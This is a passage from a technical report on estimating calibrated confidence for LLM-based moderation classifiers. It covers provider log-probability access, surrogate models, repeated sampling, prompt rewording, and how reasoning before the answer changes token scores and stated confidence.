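Almost all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as 50%, so breaking ties accounts for 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 of the 4.0 points. For Llama, which tied in 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Averaging therefore made little overall difference in pairs where the printed grades already differed.

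Even on a longer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 20% of pairs, compared with 3% for the rounded mean. This fits the tendency to give a few round numbers.

Wang and colleagues also found that the mean helps less when the judge reasons before grading, because the grade probabilities then concentrate on fewer values. Any token score that comes after a reasoning trace should show the same effect.

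### Which providers return log-probabilities

Recent papers disagree about access to token probabilities, especially for OpenAI's models. Merdjanovska and colleagues name OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services that don't return log-probabilities. Sun and colleagues obtained them from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but count seven of their nine models, all except GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, as not exposing them. One of the seven is GPT-4.1-nano, although a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request to it for 20 alternatives per token worked. Another is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, so anyone who runs it can read its probabilities. Their count therefore reflects the services they used more than the models themselves.

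For OpenAI's newer models, access to log-probabilities depends on the reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 supports them only with reasoning effort set to "none", its default. Requesting them with any other setting raises an error, as does requesting them from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano at any setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise requires developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't return log-probabilities.

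A request can succeed without returning log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who tested GPT-5.1 found that this happened when the request set only the number of alternatives and did not also explicitly include log-probabilities in the output. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever the request enforced a fixed JSON format, while GPT-4.1 returned the values. Many classifiers use such formats to make replies easy for software to read, so an operator should test the exact request before relying on it.

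Google has moved away from log-probabilities, which it introduced on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong announced. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers report that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked and then began to fail on the same day. When J_Kvt later asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the change was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It is unclear whether this also applies to Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026.

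Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities when J_Kvt tested it, although a developer in the earlier thread had reported a failure with 2.5 too. But new customers may not be able to use it, because Google limited the 2.5 models in September 2026 to people who had actively used them before, according to the Gemini API changelog.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

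| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes on Vertex AI, with up to 20 alternatives |
| Claude | No |
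| Open models that the user runs | Yes, for every token |

The marketplace could therefore still use label-token scores with a small commercial model or an open one. With OpenAI's models, it would have to turn off reasoning to get them. It would also have to check that the scores were still available whenever it moved to a new version, since Google withdrew the feature from models that had offered it.

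### Borrowing probabilities from another model

If the preferred model returns only text, an operator can read the probabilities of a different model, called a surrogate. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar proposed this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), when GPT-4 and Claude did not provide token probabilities. A closed model such as GPT-4 answered a question, and an open model such as Llama 2 supplied the probability for that answer.

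"Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show" measured how well confidence scores rank GPT-4's answers, using the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (the share of questions answered), averaged over 12 question sets. GPT-4's stated confidence reached 80.5%, about 7 points above a random ranking. Token probabilities from a surrogate, a weaker model that exposes them, did better than stated confidence on 9 of the 12 sets. Combining the two scores gave the best average, 84.6%.

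A surrogate can work because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. It can also separate cases that a stated confidence leaves tied. Suppose the marketplace's closed model gives two messages a class probability of 0.85, and an open model's label-token scores for them are 0.97 and 0.60. A weighted average with 90% on the closed model gives

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.862 and 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825.

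The messages now have different scores, and the closed model's output still determines most of the ranking. The marketplace would have to use labelled messages to choose the weight, because a surrogate that applies the rule wrongly would make the ranking worse.

The surrogate's confidence doesn't account for mistakes that only the closed model makes. If the closed model misinterprets a new slang term for cash and the open model does not, the open model's confidence reflects its own interpretation. The gap in ability between the two models also matters. The 2023 results compare models from that year, so they don't show how well a small open model's confidence can identify the wrong answers of a much stronger current model.

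Later methods replace the surrogate's own judgement with training on the closed model's record of right and wrong answers. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024), Ulmer, Gubri, Lee and colleagues trained a small auxiliary model to predict another model's confidence from the text of its questions and answers. They grouped similar questions and used the share of correct answers in each group as the training target. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2025), Pedapati, Dhurandhar, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to features of a model's text outputs, and found that a regression fitted for one model also worked for others on the same dataset. Both methods need graded answers. A moderation team that reviews only flagged messages already has grades for those, but would have to review a random sample of the messages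 its model let through before training on them.

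## Repeated sampling: estimating a probability by counting answers

If the provider returns only text, the marketplace can send the same yes/no prompt several times and count the answers to estimate its preferred model's own probability, instead of using another model's probabilities. The estimate is noisy with few calls. Even a perfect estimate measures only how consistently the model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

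### What the count approaches

Suppose the marketplace sends a prompt repeatedly, discards any reply that is neither "yes" nor "no", and keeps K answers. The sampled frequency of "yes" is the share of those K answers that are "yes".

At a sampling temperature of 1, with no reasoning before the answer, the software samples each answer from the next-token distribution, so each usable answer is "yes" with a probability equal to the label-token score. As K grows, the sampled frequency approaches that score. For the message about card fees, whose label-token score was 0.35, about 350 of 1,000 usable answers would be "yes".

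At another temperature T, the count approaches a different number. If s is the label-token score and each label has only one spelling, the limit is

s^(1/T) / (s^(1/T) + (1 − s)^(1/T)).

Sampling at temperature T divides the logit of s by T, so changing T has the same effect on the limit as temperature scaling. A score of 0.99 gives a limit of 0.91 at T = 2 and 0.9986 at T = 0.7. The order of the limits doesn't change, but a low temperature pushes them towards 0 and 1, where a small number of answers isn't enough to distinguish them. If the provider ignores the temperature setting, the operator doesn't know which limit the count approaches.

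Another common setting, top-p, limits the software's choice to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to p. With top-p at 0.95 and a probability of 0.96 for "yes", "no" can never appear. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, a yes/no classifier with these settings would return "yes" every time for any message with a label-token score above about 0.89. To estimate the token probability, the operator should set both temperature and top-p to 1.

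Gabriel and Wang describe sampling as a compute-heavy way to measure uncertainty that the first token's probabilities already show. They tested three open models on short factual questions, comparing the agreement among ten sampled answers with a score from the first token of a single answer. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67. Adding agreement to the token score raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by only 0.021 on average. An operator who can read token probabilities therefore has little reason to sample unless the model reasons before answering. In that case, counting sampled answers averages over different reasoning traces.

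### Sampling error and the number of levels

If each answer is "yes" with probability p, the standard error of the sampled frequency, which is its typical distance from p, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K).

For p = 0.9 and K = 10, the standard error is √(0.09/10) ≈ 0.095, so the estimate usually lies between 0.8 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as many calls. The formula assumes independent answers, so each must come from a separate call. If the model lists ten answers in one reply, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones.

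K answers can produce only K + 1 frequencies: 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. Selective prediction has only K/2 + 1 confidence levels for even K and (K + 1)/2 for odd K, because frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 both give q = 0.7. Ten answers therefore give 11 frequencies but 6 confidence levels. According to Beyazit and colleagues, sampling methods need tens to hundreds of calls per case to produce a nearly continuous score.

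In practice, repeated sampling gives most cases the same confidence of 1. In Sun and colleagues' data, the label-token confidence was above 0.99 in at least 65% of cases. Ten answers sampled from such a distribution all agree at least 90% of the time, so they would all agree in more than half of all cases.

### Separating probabilities near 1

The chance that all K answers are "yes" is p^K.

| Probability of "yes" | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
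|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose one message has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.999. With 20 answers for each, both sets of answers are unanimous 80% of the time, so the messages tie. The counts rank the messages correctly 18% of the time and incorrectly 2% of the time.

To estimate how many answers would separate them, we can require the difference between the two probabilities to be at least twice its standard error. This gives

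K ≥ 4 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, K is 4 × (0.0099 + 0.0010) / 0.009² ≈ 540. The formula is approximate because "no" answers are so rare here, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. With 500 answers each, the 0.99 message gets 5 "no" answers on average and the 0.999 message gets 0.5, and the counts put them in the right order about 97% of the time. Collecting 500 answers for each of the marketplace's 10,000 messages would take 5 million calls a day. Separating 0.6 from 0.9 takes only about 15 answers per message.

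The marketplace's threshold of 0.98 for automatic blocking causes a similar problem. With 20 answers, only a unanimous "yes" passes, because 19 out of 20 is 0.95. But a message with a probability of 0.9 gets a unanimous "yes" 12% of the time. For a message at exactly 0.98, the marketplace would need at least 149 answers to keep that chance below 5%.

A higher temperature can reduce the number of calls. At T = 2, the two probabilities become 0.909 and 0.969, and the formula gives about 120 answers instead of 540. The operator could then multiply the logit of each frequency by 2 to recover the original scale. But a higher temperature also makes tokens other than "yes" and "no" more likely, so more replies would be unusable.

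### Agreement and the chance of being right

With enough calls, the marketplace can measure precisely how often the model says "yes". How well that frequency estimates the chance that "yes" is correct depends on how the developer trained the model.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a model's answer probabilities might match how often those answers are right. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Training on ordinary text should make this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. With a one-word yes/no answer, the model computes this distribution directly.

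To test the theory, they sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Nearly all base models, which have only learned to continue text, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. This held for both trivia and mathematics, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

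The theory does not cover models tuned to maximize a reward, and many of the tuned models in the experiment were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of a Mistral model, the base version and one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one tuned further with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. This is a serious limitation because companies usually use tuned models as classifiers.

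Agreement can still help find errors in tuned models. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four GPT and Claude models. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all five agree. Entropy's AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the useful information was in whether the model was unanimous, because with two labels the only other possible splits are 4–1 and 3–2.

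Agreement was less informative on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The questions were competition mathematics and four-choice graduate science. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

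These questions are much harder than most moderation decisions, and some may have had wrong answer keys, so the 48% is a poor guide to a typical classifier's error rate. But GPT-4.1 was the more consistent of the two models and slightly less accurate, so more agreement doesn't imply more accuracy.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied unanimous errors, where 15 sampled answers and the model's most likely answer are all wrong and share the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer errors of other kinds, but unanimous errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A score based on the entropy of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting unanimous errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

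The low AUROC follows largely from the definition. A unanimous error has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so it can at best tie with correct answers. The AUROC for such errors should therefore be at most 0.5, apart from measurement noise. The more important result is that larger models don't make fewer unanimous errors. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unanimity more common. If a model has a 90% probability of answering a yes/no question wrongly at T = 1, 15 sampled answers would all be wrong 21% of the time at that temperature and 83% of the time at T = 0.5.

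Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine this agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate which wrong answers the model preferred, then simulated independent answers with the same preferences. On the science questions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in other runs where the majority was wrong. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Most wrong majorities therefore behave like independent draws from a distribution that favours a particular wrong answer, so more samples measure that distribution more precisely but don't expose the error.

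Majority voting is also less suited to yes/no classifiers than to open questions. It works well on open questions partly because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while right answers coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it was 0.38 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.65 on four-choice science questions, and reasoning increased it on both. With only two labels, the chance is always 1. If the model gives a message the wrong label 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time with 5 answers and 97% with 21.

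Suppose sellers start writing "usual way?" when they want cash, and the model interprets the phrase as being about delivery. It might answer "no" 20 times out of 20, and another 100 calls would not reveal the mistake. The sampled frequency of "yes" can still rank most messages well because it reflects the label, as a converted stated confidence does. Unanimous answers are less reliable for deciding that a message needs no review.

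### Averaging stated confidence

Counting uses only the label in each reply. If the prompt also asks for a confidence, the marketplace can convert each reply to a probability of "yes" and average the results. Suppose five calls return "no, 70", "no, 80", "yes, 60", "no, 70" and "no, 90". The probabilities of "yes" are 0.30, 0.20, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which average 0.30. Counting the labels gives 0.20.

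The average of the stated scores can take more values than the count of "yes" answers. If the model states scores from 0 to 100 in multiples of five, five replies allow 101 possible averages but only six possible counts. In practice the model uses fewer scores, but the average can still separate two messages that both get five "yes" answers.

The average also has less sampling error than a count. Numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of m vary most when each is 0 or 1, as in a count, so the standard error of the average can't exceed √(m(1 − m)/K). In the example, this limit is 0.20, and the error estimated from the spread of the five numbers is 0.08. Averaging doesn't correct overconfidence, though, because if the stated confidence is 95 in every reply, the average is also 95.

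For open questions, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the confidence in each group and chose the group with the highest average. On a yes/no question, this rule could choose a single "yes" with 90% confidence over nine "no" replies that average 80%. Averaging the probability of "yes" across all ten replies avoids this, because the nine "no" replies each count too, with an average probability of 0.2 for "yes". The overall average is 0.27, so the prediction remains "no".

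### Changing the wording

Repeating an identical prompt can't show how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. Ding tested a related problem by reordering the answer options in 48 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of those questions, so some of its agreement under a fixed order reflected a bias toward certain positions.

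To include this uncertainty in the score, an operator can use several versions of the prompt and count or average the results. *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025) used an LLM to write 15 versions of each of 179 questions, then measured uncertainty by the distribution of the predicted classes. The paper warns that automatic rewording may change a question's meaning.

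That risk is greater in moderation, where the exact wording of a message is part of the evidence. Rewriting "Can we sort out the money when you pick it up?" as "Can I pay you in cash?" would turn an ambiguous message into a likely violation. The marketplace should therefore reword the instructions and leave the message unchanged. Its staff can check each version of the instructions once and reuse it. The marketplace can also alternate between "Answer yes or no" and "Answer no or yes".

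The resulting score approaches the average probability across the versions. If three versions of the instructions give probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the average is 0.78, while repeating only the first would give a score near 0.99. If the provider returns log-probabilities, one call per version gives this average without sampling error.

The evidence for better calibration comes mostly from other kinds of model. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averaged a robot-control model's confidence over 20 versions of each instruction. This improved ECE more than the Brier score, which suggests that it corrected the general level of confidence more than it helped separate successes from failures. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used the original question and ten rewordings, because earlier work by Zollo and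 Zemel had found little further gain in calibration beyond ten.

### How many answers are enough

The Brier score shows why the gains shrink. If p is the probability that the count approaches and y is the true label, the expected squared error of a sampled frequency is

(p − y)² + p(1 − p)/K.

Sampling more answers reduces only the second term, which is at most 0.25/K. Going from 1 to 10 answers can improve the average Brier score by up to 0.225, and going from 20 to 100 can improve it by at most 0.01. The first term, which includes any errors the model makes consistently, stays the same.

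Measurements support this. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and simulated smaller numbers of samples. Calibration and AUROC improved steadily with more answers, but 10 to 20 were enough for stable calibration estimates, and 100 added little.

An operator can run a similar test on labelled cases. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) collected ten answers per question, repeatedly drew K of them at random and calculated the AUROC for each K. This shows where the AUROC levels off as K increases, without new calls for every value of K.

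Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, studied sampling error in a more complicated score. After the model answered, they asked it about 50 further questions, such as whether it could explain its answer, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. A logistic regression then used these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the operator can estimate each one by sampling k answers to that follow-up question.

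Sam and colleagues prove that, with n labelled cases, the fitted weights approach the best possible weights at a rate of

O(1/√n + √n/k).

The first term is the usual error from having a limited number of labelled cases, and the second comes from sampling. The second term vanishes only if k grows faster than √n. For a fixed k, the bound gets worse as labelled cases are added. This is probably too pessimistic, because sampling noise would normally bias the weights by an amount that depends on k and does not grow with the number of labelled cases.

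In an experiment with GPT-3.5, replacing the true probabilities with sampled estimates lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. The samples were drawn from probabilities already on hand, so the test did not require separate calls. With text-only access, ten answers to each of 50 questions would take 500 calls per case. Asking more follow-up questions also improved the predictions, but by less and less.

Another way to save calls is to stop once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's simulation on the 50-answer data, such a rule needed an average of 19.8 answers per question and did not increase the error rate of the majority answer. This works well if the marketplace only needs a label, but for a ranking it stops too early on the messages that are hardest to separate. Messages with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, for example, would both usually get only "yes" in their first few answers. To order the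 top of its queue, the marketplace would have to use most of its calls on the messages whose first answers were all "yes".

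## What reasoning before the answer does to each score

Reasoning usually makes a model's labels more accurate, but it also changes what the scores measure. The label's token probability moves even closer to 0 or 1, and a single reading no longer shows how often the model would answer "yes". Stated confidence often becomes more reliable.

### An average over traces

Write x for the prompt and r for a reasoning trace. The model produces a particular trace with probability P(r | x), then answers "yes" with probability P(yes | x, r). The probability that a run ends in "yes" is therefore

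P(yes | x) = sum over traces r of P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses this formula and notes that the result differs from the probability the model gives when it answers without a trace. The sum over every possible trace can't be computed directly, but averaging over K sampled traces estimates it. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses this approach to find answers that many different traces support, even if no single trace is likely.

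Suppose the marketplace runs the message about card fees ten times. In seven traces, the model interprets "sort out the money when you pick it up" as a proposal to pay in cash, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.999. In the other three, it interprets the phrase as a question about timing, and "yes" has a probability of 0.001. The average is

(7 × 0.999 + 3 × 0.001) / 10 ≈ 0.70,

but anyone who ran the prompt once would see 0.999 or 0.001. With thresholds of 0.98 for blocking and 0.05 for allowing, the marketplace would block the message in 70% of runs and let it through in 30%. It would never send the message to staff.

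When the model reasons before answering, its uncertainty lies in the steps where its reasoning traces differ between samples. Once the model has written "so the buyer is proposing cash, which breaks the rule", "yes" is almost the only plausible continuation, so the probability of "yes" mostly reflects the conclusion already written.

This makes a single reading poor for ranking too. Suppose 95% of the traces for a second message end in "yes". If the marketplace runs each message once, the two get the same label 68% of the time, and their order then depends on tiny differences in score, such as 0.9990 against 0.9993.

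Log-probabilities also add little to a count of the labels. In the example, the average of ten token scores and the share of "yes" in ten answers both have a standard error of about 0.145. Token scores would help more if the answer were still uncertain after each trace. If "yes" had a probability of 0.70 after every trace, a single token score would give the exact average, while the share of "yes" in ten answers would still have a standard error of about 0.145.

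| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Token score without reasoning | The model's immediate probability of "yes" |
| Token score after one trace | How strongly that trace leads to "yes" |
| Verbalized confidence after one trace | The chance that the answer is right, given that trace |
| Sampled frequency over several traces | How often the model's reasoning ends in "yes" |
| Average token score over several traces | The same, with slightly less sampling error |

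*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about a question, which researchers often estimate by sampling several answers, from uncertainty about an answer given one particular reasoning trace.

### How reasoning inflates the token score

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered each question twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong.

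Better answers can't explain the whole increase. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, its accuracy was the same, but ECE still rose for all seven models. It went from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, ECE fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, presumably because their accuracy rose enough to offset the higher probabilities.

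The label does not always follow from the reasoning. In one example, the model described all four options as symptoms of an allergic reaction, then correctly picked one as the exception. That option's probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning, although the reasoning did not support the choice. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, while correct reasoning typically led to probabilities above 99%. Small differences between probabilities near 1 may therefore still be informative.

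Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, stopped the model after each token of its reasoning trace and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily, but this is partly a selection effect, because every false alarm has to end with a high probability.

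Reasoning can remove many more false alarms than it creates. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false alarms. Many of these have scores close to 1, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also miss real violations.

### Better labels can come with a worse ranking

The effect on ranking is clear in search. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer "true" or "false" when asked whether a passage was relevant to a query, then sorted the passages by the probability of "true". They trained one version with reasoning traces and another on the same queries, passages and labels without the traces. They also tested the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off.

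The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models on two collections of search queries. The measure is NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are ranked closer to the top.

| Version | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Switching off the reasoning improved the ranking, even though it lowered the F1 of the true/false labels on four of the five MS MARCO test sets. On one of those sets, 21.4% of the scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9 with reasoning off, and almost none did with it on. The reasoning model could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but it gave nearly all the relevant ones the same score. Sampling several reasoning traces per passage improved its ranking, but it still ranked passages less well than the version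 trained without reasoning.

Relevance comes in degrees, so middle scores may be more useful in search than in deciding whether a message breaks a rule. The quality of the answers that LLM judges grade also comes in degrees. Wang and colleagues, who compared the most likely grade with the average grade, also tested their four judges with and without a short explanation before the grade. When they used the average grade, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

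Reasoning concentrated the grade probabilities on fewer values. On one test set, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 72.2% when scoring by the most likely grade, and from 72.7% to 79.3% when scoring by the average grade. The larger gain for the average suggests that reasoning had mainly removed information about small differences in quality.

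Reasoning did help the three smaller judges when they had to name the better of two answers instead of grading them. Using the average, Llama's accuracy on the same test set was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. Comparing two answers directly may be too hard for a small model without intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per task and did not test whether averaging over several explanations would restore the lost information.

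### Recall when false alarms must stay below 1%

Chegini and colleagues measured how this affects classifiers that must raise few false alarms. They had models detect unsafe content and answers unsupported by a source document, with and without reasoning first. The table's last column shows the highest recall a threshold can reach while flagging at most 1% of negatives. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

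| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, unsafe content | 76.9% → 80.6% | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe content | 80.4% → 80.6% | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 81.4% → 85.8% | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8% → 39.2% |

All three models labelled cases more accurately with reasoning but caught fewer positives at the strict threshold. For unsupported answers, even AUROC improved, because reasoning improved most of the ranking and worsened only the top. At a false positive rate of 15%, QwQ's recall on this task was 84.8% with reasoning and 77.4% without.

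The effect of reasoning varies much more between datasets than the averages suggest. On questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ's recall at a false positive rate of 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. On questions about financial reports, it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, and recall at a false positive rate of 15% from 29.6% to 92.0%. QwQ's direct answers to the financial questions were not much better than guessing, so reasoning could not have made their ranking much worse.

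These token scores all come from a single trace per case. Averaging the scores over several traces might work better, but Chegini and colleagues did not test this.

A comparison of token scores with stated confidence used one prompt that asked QwQ for a label and a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the average recall at 1% on the nine safety datasets.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
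|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The token score was far better than the other score when the model answered without reasoning, but the two were almost equal when it reasoned first. With reasoning, an operator who had access only to the model's text would therefore have lost little.

Stated confidence had a recall of zero on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. The rank correlation between the two scores was above 0.8 on average, so they mostly ordered the items the same way. The recall was probably zero on these datasets because more than 1% of the safe items tied at the highest stated score.

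Chegini and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised its recall with reasoning on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but scoring without reasoning still worked better.

Averaging the token scores from one run with reasoning and one without worked better. Suppose reasoning gives two messages the same score of 0.999, while their direct scores are 0.95 and 0.60. The averages are 0.97 and 0.80. A third message with a reasoned score of 0.001 and a direct score of 0.95 gets 0.48. In effect, the reasoned label places a message in the top or bottom half of the ranking, and the direct score orders the messages within that half.

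With QwQ, the average had a recall of 79.2% on the COVID-19 questions, better than either run alone. The average is not always best, though. For Qwen2.5-32B on unsafe content, recall at 1% was 36.1% without reasoning, 24.1% with it and 33.0% for the average.

### Reasoning can improve stated confidence

A stated confidence can reflect more of the reasoning trace than the label's token probability does. If the trace contains two readings of a message and a tentative choice between them, "yes" may have a probability of 0.99 while the model writes a confidence of 70. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that models do use their traces this way.

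One study compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models, on six sets of trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both kinds wrote out their reasoning, then chose one of ten confidence bands. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The published tables give identical results for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every dataset. One set is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 may slightly overstate the evidence.

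Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than its non-reasoning version (57.0% compared with 64.0%), but its AUROC was higher (0.721 compared with 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues then edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. The table shows the results on trivia.

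| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had little effect. Removing the alternatives it had considered made calibration about as poor as removing the whole reasoning trace. Without the hedging phrases, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The answers at 65% were mostly wrong, so the confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

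Adding "Wait" to make a model reason longer did not consistently improve its calibration. Ordinary models were better calibrated when given three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives. On trivia, this reduced GLM-4's ECE from 0.150 to 0.029.

In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a hint from the answer options. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to choose the closest one. Yes/no questions lack this hint because both possible answers are always available.

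Overconfidence remains common in reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most were at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. Model size may partly explain the difference from the results of Yoon and colleagues, who mostly used models with 32 billion parameters and found that reasoning helped larger models more.

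### Two traces and two signals

An operator who can run more than one trace could average the stated confidences, count how often each answer appears, or do both. Maksym Del and colleagues compared these options in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, science and related subjects, and the humanities.

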